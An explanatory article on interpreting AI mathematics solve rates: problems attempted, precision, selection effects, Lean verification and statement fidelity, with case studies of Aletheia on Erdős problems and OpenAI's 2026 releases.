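# How to read a claimed solve rate in AI mathematics: problems tried, attempts, compute and prompts

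## What a solve rate says, and what it leaves out

The solve rate of an AI system in mathematics is the number of problems it solved divided by the number it attempted, including every failure, under stated rules for counting both. Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI laboratories announced many mathematical results, some on questions more than a century old, but often gave only the number solved. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it presented as a selection of results. Willison (2026), a software developer, remarked that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the same money on without solving them. Seven weeks later, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI credited a newer model with solving more than 100 long-standing open problems, again without giving the number of problems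 tried.

A model with almost any level of reliability could produce a given count of solved problems, depending on how many it tried. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems. That would be a solve rate of 93% if the model had tried 400 problems, but under 1% if it had tried 40,000. OpenAI did give the number tried this time, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which makes the rate roughly 9.3%. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao described AI models as achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

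### From a prompt to a checked proof

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Companies charge for a model's use by the token. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is $50 per million.

The prompt is the text that people give the model. It may contain little more than the problem. In August 2026, for example, an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude, challenged an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. A prompt may also include pages of background, hints and suggested methods, as well as any messages people send later in the work.

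The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, checks its output and restarts it when it fails. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes both the prompt and the harness for its FrontierMath test. The prompt first explains to the model how the exercise works. The harness lets the model reason and run Python code, and the model must then submit a small Python function that returns the answer. The same model may well get a different score with a different harness, so a solve rate measures the model and harness together.

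An agent is a model that works through a harness over many steps, reading, running code and deciding what to do next. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account of a large group of agents working on one problem. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of a viscous fluid allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's staff divided the agents into groups and asked some to prove that this cannot happen and others to prove that it can. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. After a smaller set of agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents over from other famous problems and added the new result to their prompts. Later, staff used another program to collect the most useful ideas from each group and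 shared them with the other groups. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. The solution came 88 hours after the start and took about 130 billion output tokens.

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came far more simply, from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. A tally of problems solved counts each result as one, whichever kind of effort produced it.

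A model's reasoning trace is the working it usually writes out before giving an answer. A raw trace would include the dead ends, but the person or program producing a summary may leave them out. OpenAI published ten summaries for the October release, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, objected to the company's calling them reasoning traces.

The output is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, a proof in Lean, or both. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of mathematics already verified in Lean. Every proof must pass Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step. Any single checker can have a bug, so Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers on the same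 proof, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

Proof checkers do not verify that the statement proved is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts zero among them and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the false version. But if a mistake made the statement easier to prove while leaving it true, the proof would pass and the mistake could go unnoticed. Statement fidelity, the match between the formal statement and the original problem, therefore needs a separate check, usually by a person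 who knows both Lean and the field.

### Correctness, solve rate and precision

Announcements tend to run three questions together: whether a particular proof is correct, how often the system solves problems of that kind (the solve rate), and how often the solutions it puts forward are correct (the precision).

Suppose a laboratory gives its system 100 problems. The system proposes solutions to 20 and offers none for the other 80. Experts check the 20 solutions and find that 10 are correct.

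- Solve rate: 10 correct ÷ 100 attempted = 10%
- Precision: 10 correct ÷ 20 put forward = 50%

The solve rate equals the share of problems for which the system offers a solution times the precision (here 20% × 50% = 10%), but neither the solve rate nor the precision determines the other. A system that offered only the 10 correct solutions would have a solve rate of 10% and a precision of 100%. A system that offered solutions to all 100 problems, 90 of them wrong, would have a solve rate and a precision of 10%.

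Something close to that last case happened in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen them because the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. According to The Sociable, the First Proof team ran its own trial and got confident proofs from AI systems for all ten questions, but only two survived expert review. The solve rate and precision were both 20%, though both figures are rough with only ten questions.

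Now suppose the laboratory in the invented example discards its 10 wrong solutions and publishes the 10 right ones. Readers see ten correct proofs out of ten, a figure that matches neither the solve rate nor the precision and depends as much on the experts as on the system. Selection may also affect the real October collection, from which OpenAI has withdrawn three of 722 papers, about 0.4%, over a sign error. That is the collection's known error rate after whatever checking came before release, so it doesn't give the precision of the model's raw output. The rate may also rise. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's own warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

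A solve rate also depends on the "stated rules" in the definition. Four mathematicians, including Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported every result. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better solutions by rewriting its own candidate programs. According to Quanta Magazine, the system improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in 8. The solve rate is therefore 34% if only improvements count and 88% if matches count too.

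### What a correct proof settles

The Riemann hypothesis is now proved, and it is the clearest case of a proof whose correctness was settled without a solve rate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came with no paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its signatories certified that the statement was Mathlib's own, which experts had vetted long before; that dozens of people had compiled the code; that two separate tools confirmed the proved theorem matched that statement exactly; and that several independent checkers accepted the proof.

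None of this shows how often Claude can do such a thing. The 17 million lines would be the same whether they came from the first attempt or the thousandth. At least one attempt is known to have failed. In August, Anthropic set a Claude model on the problem, and it did not prove the hypothesis, though it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude also had human help in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Failed attempts and human guidance don't make the theorem any less true, but they change what an observer should expect from the next hard problem.

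Someone who wants to use a theorem needs only a correct proof, but a mathematician choosing a tool also needs to know its precision, which determines how many proofs they must read for each correct one. That is two on average at 50%, and five at the 20% of the First Proof trial. A tool with low precision can still be useful. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT "kept giving me incorrect proofs" of a conjecture in optimization theory. But the proofs contained some correct steps, and because Ryu could recognize these and feed them back, about 12 hours of work over three days produced a proof of a simplified version. The full result followed within days.

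A funder cares more about the solve rate, since failures also cost money. If each of the 100 problems in the invented example costs $1,000 to try, the total is $100,000. With 10 problems solved, that comes to $10,000 per solved problem, ten times the figure from counting only the spending on the successes.

Forecasters of AI progress need solve rates from different dates, on comparable problems and under comparable conditions. OpenAI announced ten results in August and results on 372 problems in October. Some of that increase surely came from a better model and some from trying thousands of problems, but nobody outside the company can work out how much each contributed without knowing how many problems it tried in August. Regulators need only one verified proof to establish that a capability exists, but they need the solve rate and the precision to judge how widely and cheaply people could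 use it, or whether anyone could safely act on the system's output without checking it. The laboratories themselves invite people to judge AI progress from their results. OpenAI, for example, said it published the Navier–Stokes result partly to inform the world about the pace of that progress.

Outsiders would ordinarily settle such questions by running the system themselves, but they cannot do so for many of these results because the models were unreleased. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is an independent group of nine mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study, who advise AI companies without payment. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asked laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models closed to other scientists. While the practice continues, most of what outsiders know about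 these systems' solve rates comes from the laboratories' announcements.

### The announcements, and what to check in them

The main announcements range from a school competition to two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Six were still open as of September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed some 80 years ago, concerns how many pairs of points in an arrangement can be the same distance apart. OpenAI told Shein (2026, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*) that outside mathematicians had reviewed its model's disproof.

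| Date | Announcement | Figure given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 problems; 35 of 42 points for OpenAI's model | Quanta Magazine; The Sociable |
| February 2026 | First Proof | Over half of 10 questions; at least 5 by OpenAI's estimate of its own model | Quanta Magazine; OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit-distance conjecture | 1 conjecture | Shein |
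| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI's ten results | 10 results | OpenAI |
| 8 September 2026 | Navier–Stokes | 1 Millennium Prize Problem | OpenAI |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 372 problems, from about 4,000 | Leech and colleagues |
| 20 November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | 1 Millennium Prize Problem | Lean and Mathlib communities |

Someone who has to judge one of these figures, or the next one, can put these questions to it, starting with the fraction itself and moving on to the conditions behind it:

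1. What did the laboratory count as solved? A special case or a partial result may be in the total.
2. How many problems did the system try, and who chose them?
3. How many attempts did each problem get? The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, written pass@k, generally rises with k.
4. How much computation went into each problem, including the ones that failed?
5. What did people supply, in the first prompt and afterwards?
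6. How does the system do on tests whose problems someone else fixed in advance?
7. Can anyone outside the laboratory repeat the result?

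## Deciding what was counted as solved

OpenAI's October 2026 release can accurately be described as containing 722 papers, 372 problems or about 234 full solutions. The 9.3% solve rate is the 372 problems divided by the roughly 4,000 tried. Counting only the full solutions lowers it to 5.9%. Dividing the 722 papers by the 4,000 problems wouldn't give a solve rate, because papers and problems are different units.

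### Full solutions, special cases and partial results

OpenAI arranged the October papers in 372 groups, one for each problem. According to Leech and colleagues, the company classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions and 100 special cases, which leaves about 37 problems in neither class. A headline of "372 problems solved" would therefore include about 138 that OpenAI did not class as fully solved.

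A proof of a special case covers only some of the objects in the original question. For example, a conjecture might concern every dimension and the proof only dimension three. The special case may contain most of the difficulty of the full problem or very little of it, and only someone who knows the field can tell which.

Whether a result is full or partial also depends on how one words the problem. The Riemann hypothesis concerns zeros whose real part is between 0 and 1, and says that they all have real part 1/2. *The Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, one of the October papers, proves that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem clears a quarter of the strip between 0 and 1, where earlier mathematicians had cleared only a thin sliver. This is a complete proof of the weaker statement in the title, but only a partial result on the Riemann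 hypothesis itself, a full proof of which followed about six weeks later. It is also among the most important results in the release, which is a reason not to assume that full solutions matter more than partial ones.

Counterexamples make up 78 of the 372 results, or 21%. These are full solutions in the ordinary sense, since one exception refutes a general claim, but mathematicians may still wonder whether a small change would make the claim true.

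OpenAI also filtered the results for significance after the model had finished. The model may therefore have correctly solved some of the other 3,600 or so problems, with solutions the company thought too minor to release. If so, it finds correct answers more than 9.3% of the time. The 9.3% figure is closer to the rate at which the model produces something OpenAI considers worth publishing.

Such a filter is also hard to apply evenly, because the people judging a problem's importance already know that the model has solved it. Epoch AI avoided this in its collection of unsolved problems by rating each problem in advance. Its *About FrontierMath* defines a "breakthrough", for example, as a result that the median mathematician would want to know about even outside their own area. When several ratings seemed plausible, Epoch AI chose the most modest one so that it would not have to downgrade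 a problem after someone solved it. For the October release, the closest thing to an outside rating is an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 of them.

### Papers, problems and theorems

The October release averages 1.9 papers per problem, and many of the papers depend on one another. One paper addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem with the model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results in the release. Four further papers cite the theorem about the strip. The 722 papers are not independent trials for estimating an error rate, because a mistake in one can invalidate several.

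On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). This counts as three failed papers but only one mistake. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. If each repair concerned a separate paper, 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%, were withdrawn or repaired, which shows how often the model's first version was found to need correction. A repaired proof still counts as a solution, so only the three withdrawals, or 0.4% of the papers, reduce the number of solved results.

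The count of August's ten results also depends on the unit. Ten is the number of topics, but OpenAI's files list twelve main theorems, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes.

### New proofs and old ones

ErdosProblems.com, a website Thomas Bloom started in 2023, collects the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. In early 2026 it had 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved. The label "open" on the site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, so an "open" problem may already have been solved.

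In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues note in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) that GPT-5 had found solutions already in the literature. The number solved was therefore ten if "solved" means that a problem can come off the open list, but zero if it means a new proof.

Finding an obscure paper that already solves a problem can save a mathematician months of work. But it shows that a system can search for an answer and recognize it, and a reader who takes it as evidence that the system can prove new theorems will misjudge how it would do on a problem that nobody has solved.

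After the October announcement, many more people began trying AI on Bloom's list, and claims of new solutions to problems 281, 333, 397 and 1026 turned out to overlap with earlier work. People on social media briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, which already had a published solution. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Problem 281 is less clear, because the AI's proof differs from the one in the literature. A laboratory could defensibly count it or leave it out, as long as it states its rule for such cases.

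### The Aletheia study, stage by stage

Feng and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, published the most complete account of how the number of problems counted as solved falls when the solutions are checked. They used Aletheia, a DeepMind research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, which writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it and revises it. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team ran it on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

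The team could not have read 700 answers, so Aletheia's own verifier filtered them first. The verifier is an AI component that reads a proof and judges, without using Lean, whether it is correct. It passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant areas, then quickly narrowed these to 27 that deserved close attention. Specialists checked the 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The final tally was as follows:

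| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia attempted the problem | 700 | 100% |
| The verifier passed an answer | 212 | 30% |
| People could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| It answered the question Erdős intended | 13 | 1.9% |
| It was apparently new, at least for part of the problem | 4 | 0.6% |
| It was apparently new and settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

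The solve rate for this experiment ranges from 0.3% to 9%, a thirtyfold difference, depending on the row. Precision also depends on the row. Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 31.5% were technically correct, 6.5% answered the intended question, and 2% contributed something new. The other 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had passed them.

These figures are slightly uncertain. The team marked 12 answers as ambiguous, often because the question was open-ended. If all 12 had counted as answers to the intended question, the total would have been 25 and the solve rate 3.6%. The verifier may also have rejected some correct answers among the 488 it did not pass, in which case more than 63 were correct.

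Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős could not have meant, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from notation and terminology. For example, "convolution" can refer to different operations on sequences, and nobody had told Aletheia which conventions Bloom's site uses. Other problems were missing a condition that had been left out on the website or by Erdős himself. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the site had copied accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts then told the team that Erdős had misstated it in the paper. Deciding which question Erdős intended can therefore require historical judgment, and an answer may be excluded from the count through no fault of the system.

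In five of the 13 remaining answers, Aletheia pointed to a published solution. In four more, it found its own proof, and the team later discovered another in the literature. The team found no signs of copying in the logs, but warned that a model may have learned an argument during training and reproduced it without attribution, a risk the team called "subconscious plagiarism". The other four answers were apparently new, though two of them addressed only one part of a multi-part problem.

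Novelty took longer to check than correctness. The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier sources. No one had found a mathematical error in the other five. If the team had announced each success as it came, it would have been publicly wrong about more than half of them. The count may fall further, because earlier answers can be hard to find. The answer to problem 1089, one of the rediscovered problems, was in a passing remark in a 1981 paper by mathematicians who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

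Experts also disagreed about what counts as a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, its most interesting result. Four accepted it and one did not, because the answer justified a key step only with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". They argued about it and never agreed. The published paper uses the output of a different run.

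The team's experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper alone, and that some are at the level of student exercises. The team thought that the right specialist could easily have settled nearly all of these problems, and that they had stayed open because few people had looked at them. Aletheia's rates are a year old and a poor guide to what AI can do now. They are still useful for reading newer announcements, because the study shows how much smaller the count of new solutions can be than the count of technically correct ones.

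### What a Lean check settles

A Lean check would have removed the 137 flawed answers, because Lean's kernel rejects false steps. It would not have removed the 50 answers to the wrong question or shown which proofs were old. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write formal proofs, also separates whether the checker accepts a proof from whether the formal statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new.

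Lean's check that a proof is correct is still very valuable. No mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on, so most rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a result wherever it appeared, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. They still have to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

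A formal statement is easier to check when experts have already examined more of the definitions it relies on. Each definition can depend on others, and a mistake in any of them can change what the statement means. Suppose someone defines a kind of geometric object and accidentally includes two conditions that contradict each other. No such object exists, so any theorem that begins "every object of this kind" is automatically true, and Lean will accept a short proof of it.

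There is little room for such a slip in the October theorem on the zeta function's zeros, because its statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's expert-checked definition of the zeta function. The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem in geometry, is much harder to state. In November 2026 a proposed Lean version relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code, because Mathlib did not yet have the definitions it needed. Xena describes another example from the company Axiom, whose system proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones known as the sporadic groups. The meaning of the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The blogger behind Xena had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the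 sporadic groups.

The blogger thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the system proved it. A classification claims that its list is complete, so a wrong definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list. The theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. This argument is much weaker for a statement where a mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

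Lean's developers deal with the problem another way, by writing the statement before anyone tries to prove it. In Lean Eval, a set of test problems, contributors write trusted formal statements once, and a program called Comparator checks each submission against them. A problem counts as solved if and only if Comparator accepts the proof. This leaves almost no room for dispute about how many problems were solved, but someone must first state each problem formally, which is a large project in itself for a question like the Hodge conjecture.

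Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the same blogger to look at the 13 million lines of Lean code. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic lent the blogger access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. "Checked in Lean" may mean that the laboratory ran the check, that an outsider did, or only that the code exists.

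### Lean coverage of the October release

OpenAI said on 6 October that it would add formal proofs as it obtained them, so any figure for how much of the release Lean has checked needs a date. It also needs a unit. On 10 October Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results, about 156 of the 372 problems, had a complete Lean proof. On 12 November Xena reported that around 45% of the 722 papers, about 325, came with some Lean code. These figures don't show that coverage rose by three percentage points, because the first counts problems with complete proofs and the second counts papers with any Lean code.

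"Some Lean code" may not include the main theorem. Of 290 theorems in the release with accompanying code, about 38, or 13%, have code that does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, without any restriction, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. The corollary is also an achievement, but the proof of the conjecture itself is still only in prose. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, and the blogger had the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were finished.

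That leaves about 252 theorems whose code does state the main result. On 10 October nobody had confirmed for the release as a whole that these formal statements matched the papers, and a month later many of the papers had still not been systematically checked. The blogger saw no reason to expect failures, but someone counting conservatively could still report three numbers: results with a Lean proof of the main theorem whose statement an expert has compared with the paper, results with a Lean proof but no such comparison, and results that rest on prose. OpenAI's single figure of 372 includes all three groups.

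### The human audit of the August results

The August release was smaller, and people have examined it more closely. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs of the main theorems for all ten results. Its files gave their review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had looked at the formalization but human peer review had not begun. noze points out that the formalization still helped outsiders, who could start by comparing twelve formal statements with the originals instead of reading 249 pages of argument.

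Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, assessed the reviews that people had written by 27 August. They did not try to reconstruct all ten proofs. They examined 23 documents, 18 of which review individual chapters of OpenAI's manuscript, while the rest set out the review standards. Every chapter had at least one report, but chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one. Across the 18 reports, they found no confirmed substantive error in any main result.

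How much confidence this deserves depends on what the reviewers did. In chapter 1, on sphere-packing bounds, one reviewer recalculated a central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Other reports focus on the structure of an argument or on whether it matches the Lean statement. The eighteen reports did not necessarily come from eighteen independent reviewers, and some reviewers used AI. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that they were partly assessing their own work, since they both organized the review project and contributed to it.

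Chapter 8 drew the most serious reservations. It proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which sets an upper limit on the volume of a convex body whose center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. Another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. Neither found a mistake. The theorem also has a Lean proof, so these doubts concern the prose argument and how well mathematicians can understand and reuse its method. Whether chapter 8 counts as "verified" depends on whether we count theorems or readable proofs.

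In chapter 6 the human reviewers made the error. One reported that a condition in a proof about quantum games used the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. The manuscript marks failure with a bar over a symbol, and the software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was correct for the altered formula, which had a counterexample, but OpenAI's manuscript did not contain that formula, and the reviewers withdrew the objection. A tally of reported errors would have included it, just as a tally of announced solutions included GPT-5's ten Erdős problems.

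Other researchers had meanwhile begun to use the results, which tested some of them in another way. Chapter 7 concerns a standard problem about lattices, finding the grid point closest to a given point. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, OpenAI's theorem rules out efficient algorithms that get within a factor of n^(1/400) of the best answer. A later paper by Z. Song rules out even the much looser factor of nearly n^(1/8). Any algorithm that achieved the first factor would also achieve the second, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the two papers define the problem in the same way.

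The support for chapter 4 is narrower. The chapter refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, the conjecture that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family of different groups that all share the same algebra. S. Zhou, working separately with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a pair of such groups. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so the refutation no longer depends on OpenAI's work alone. Zhou's pair does not establish the infinite family, so the evidence for it is still OpenAI's Lean proof and one favorable review.

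## Finding how many problems were tried and how they were chosen

Google DeepMind's Aletheia study found four apparently new solutions to Erdős problems. Those four are 15% of the 27 answers that specialists examined closely, 1.9% of the 212 that the AI verifier passed, and 0.6% of the 700 problems that the system tried. Only the 0.6% is a solve rate, because the team could identify the 27 and the 212 only after seeing Aletheia's answers, and both groups exclude problems on which the system had already failed.

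The denominator of a solve rate should include every problem the system started, even those that it or its operators gave up on early. Readers also need to know who chose the problems and when, because a laboratory can change its solve rate a great deal just by changing which problems are on the list.

### How the choice of problems changes the rate

GPT-5.4 Pro, an older OpenAI model, took a test of 100 problems that Oxford researchers had sorted by difficulty. According to the news site Aigazine, it solved 7% of all the problems but 50% of those on Level 0, which are within human reach. The higher levels contain unsolved problems. These percentages fit a set with ten Level 0 problems, of which the model solved five, and 90 harder ones, of which it solved two. Two rival models scored 3% overall and 30% on Level 0, which fits the same split.

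Ten problems are too few to measure anything precisely, but suppose the model really does solve 50% of Level 0 problems and 2.2% of the harder ones. Its overall score then depends on how many of each the test contains:

| Level 0 problems | Harder problems | Expected number solved | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 10 | 90 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7% |
| 50 | 50 | 25 + 1.1 = 26.1 | 26% |
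| 90 | 10 | 45 + 0.2 = 45.2 | 45% |

The model is equally capable in every row.

Laboratories can shift the mix of problems in the same way when they choose which open problems to try. They might favor questions that suit their system, such as those for which a program can quickly test each candidate answer. In June 2026, 16 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which warned that corporate involvement could lead researchers to favor questions "because of their amenability to A.I. methods and models". The wording comes from a New York Times article excerpted in New Savanna's *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026). The mathematicians were worried about the direction of research, but the same preference would also raise a laboratory's solve rate.

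Choosing famous problems usually lowers the solve rate, because many experts have already tried them and failed. An obscure problem may be open only because few people have looked at it, which is how the Aletheia team explained nearly all of its successes. A laboratory that solved 2% of the famous problems it tried might therefore have a better system than one that solved 20% of obscure ones.

Some laboratories choose their problems after a pilot run. Suppose a laboratory runs its system for an hour on each of 1,000 problems, sees promising progress on 60, and runs it for a week on each of those. The system solves 30. The laboratory could announce a solve rate of 50% (30 of 60) or 3% (30 of 1,000). The 50% may interest a mathematician who already has a promising start on a problem, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how the system would do on a new list of problems. The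 3% is a better guide to that.

OpenAI focused on the Navier–Stokes problem after trying its new model on a larger set of problems. On 1 September 2026 staff heard a rumor that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, so they tried the model on all six that were then open, along with a few other high-impact problems and a set of easier ones. One of the easier problems was about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI explains that after nearly 100 agents had answered the Euler question, staff judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the other Millennium Prize Problems.

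Counting only the problem that got the main effort gives one success in one try. Counting all six Millennium Prize Problems gives one in six, or 17%. The five that staff set aside belong in the denominator, though the model might have made more progress on them if the agents had kept working on them. A full count would also include the Euler question, which was a second success, and the other problems, but OpenAI did not say how many of those there were.

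A laboratory or test-maker can limit these effects by fixing the list of problems according to a rule unrelated to the system. For Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, professional mathematicians suggest questions from their own research that they would like to see solved, and rate how important a solution would be. Epoch AI tries to spread the problems evenly across those ratings and does not pick them for being difficult for AI. A solve rate on the collection still applies only to that collection, but readers know how the problems were chosen.

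### The 4,000 problems behind the October results

AGMAI, which has asked laboratories to report their failures, published recommendations on releasing AI-generated mathematics a week before OpenAI released its October results. OpenAI said it was including statistics on the number of problems attempted, among other details, "to promote scientific transparency and openness". This was much more than it had disclosed before. Still, neither the 9.3% for all 372 results nor the 5.9% for full solutions alone is a straightforward solve rate.

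The numerator and denominator may use different units. TechSpot describes the 372 as groups of results, while Leech and colleagues describe them as problems. The two descriptions agree only if each group settles exactly one of the 4,000 problems. If a group covers several related questions, it may settle two or three listed problems but add only one to the numerator. If 30 of the groups settled two listed problems each and the rest settled one each, the model would have solved 402 of the 4,000, or about 10%.

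OpenAI's filter for significance probably has a larger effect. The company dropped results it considered too minor from the numerator but left those problems in the denominator. To count consistently, it could put the minor solutions back. If there were 100 of them, the rate would rise to 11.8% (472 of 4,000). Or it could remove every minor problem from the denominator, solved or not. If there were 1,000 such problems, the rate would be 12.4% (372 of 3,000). Outsiders can't do either calculation because they don't know how many results OpenAI dropped or how many problems were minor.

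The AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems provides some evidence of the filter's effect. The release appears to contain proofs for 90 of them. If each of the 90 corresponds to one of the 372 results, the model solved at least 18% of the problems it tried from that list (90 ÷ 500), since it cannot have tried more than 500. It solved the other 282 from a pool of at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most 8.1%. On that assumption, its solve rate was more than twice as high on the most important problems as on the rest.

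This would be strange if more important problems are usually harder. The filter is one plausible explanation, since it would mostly have removed solutions to less important problems. Another is that OpenAI put more effort into the famous ones. It did so at least once, for the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function. That result did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than the average three hours of computation. Removing it barely changes the 9.3%, but including it means that the figure is not strictly the success rate of standard, low-compute runs.

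OpenAI has not published how difficult the 4,000 problems were, and this is the hardest gap to work around. Leech and colleagues call them "major open problems", but the company's filter suggests that some were minor, or that the model made only minor progress on them. If 400 of the problems were relatively easy and the model solved half, those would account for 200 of the 372 results. It would then have solved 172 of the other 3,600, or 4.8%. The overall rate of 9.3% would be a poor guide both for someone planning to use the model on a hard problem, where the relevant rate would be 4.8%, and for someone with a neglected, easier problem, where it would be 50%.

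### The 45% figure

Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but say it is lower than the 45% from OpenAI's earlier announcement. Their link for the 45% leads to a post on X by the mathematician Elliot Glazer from about 23 September. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, published two weeks before that post, does not include the figure and describes work on only a small number of problems.

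OpenAI also announced in September that its new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If the 45% refers to that work, the model must have tried more than 220 problems (100 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 222). But that connection is a guess based on the timing. The set of problems behind the 45% and the rules for counting a problem as solved remain unclear.

The 45% therefore can't be compared with the 9.3%, and the difference is not evidence that the model got worse or that OpenAI exaggerated in September. At a rate of 45%, the model would have solved 1,800 of the 4,000 October problems, almost five times the 372 that OpenAI reported. A difference between the two lists of problems could explain this gap even if the model hadn't changed. Suppose the October list contained 400 problems like those in the earlier set. At the earlier rate, the model would solve 180 of them, leaving 192 solutions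 among the other 3,600 problems, or 5.3%.
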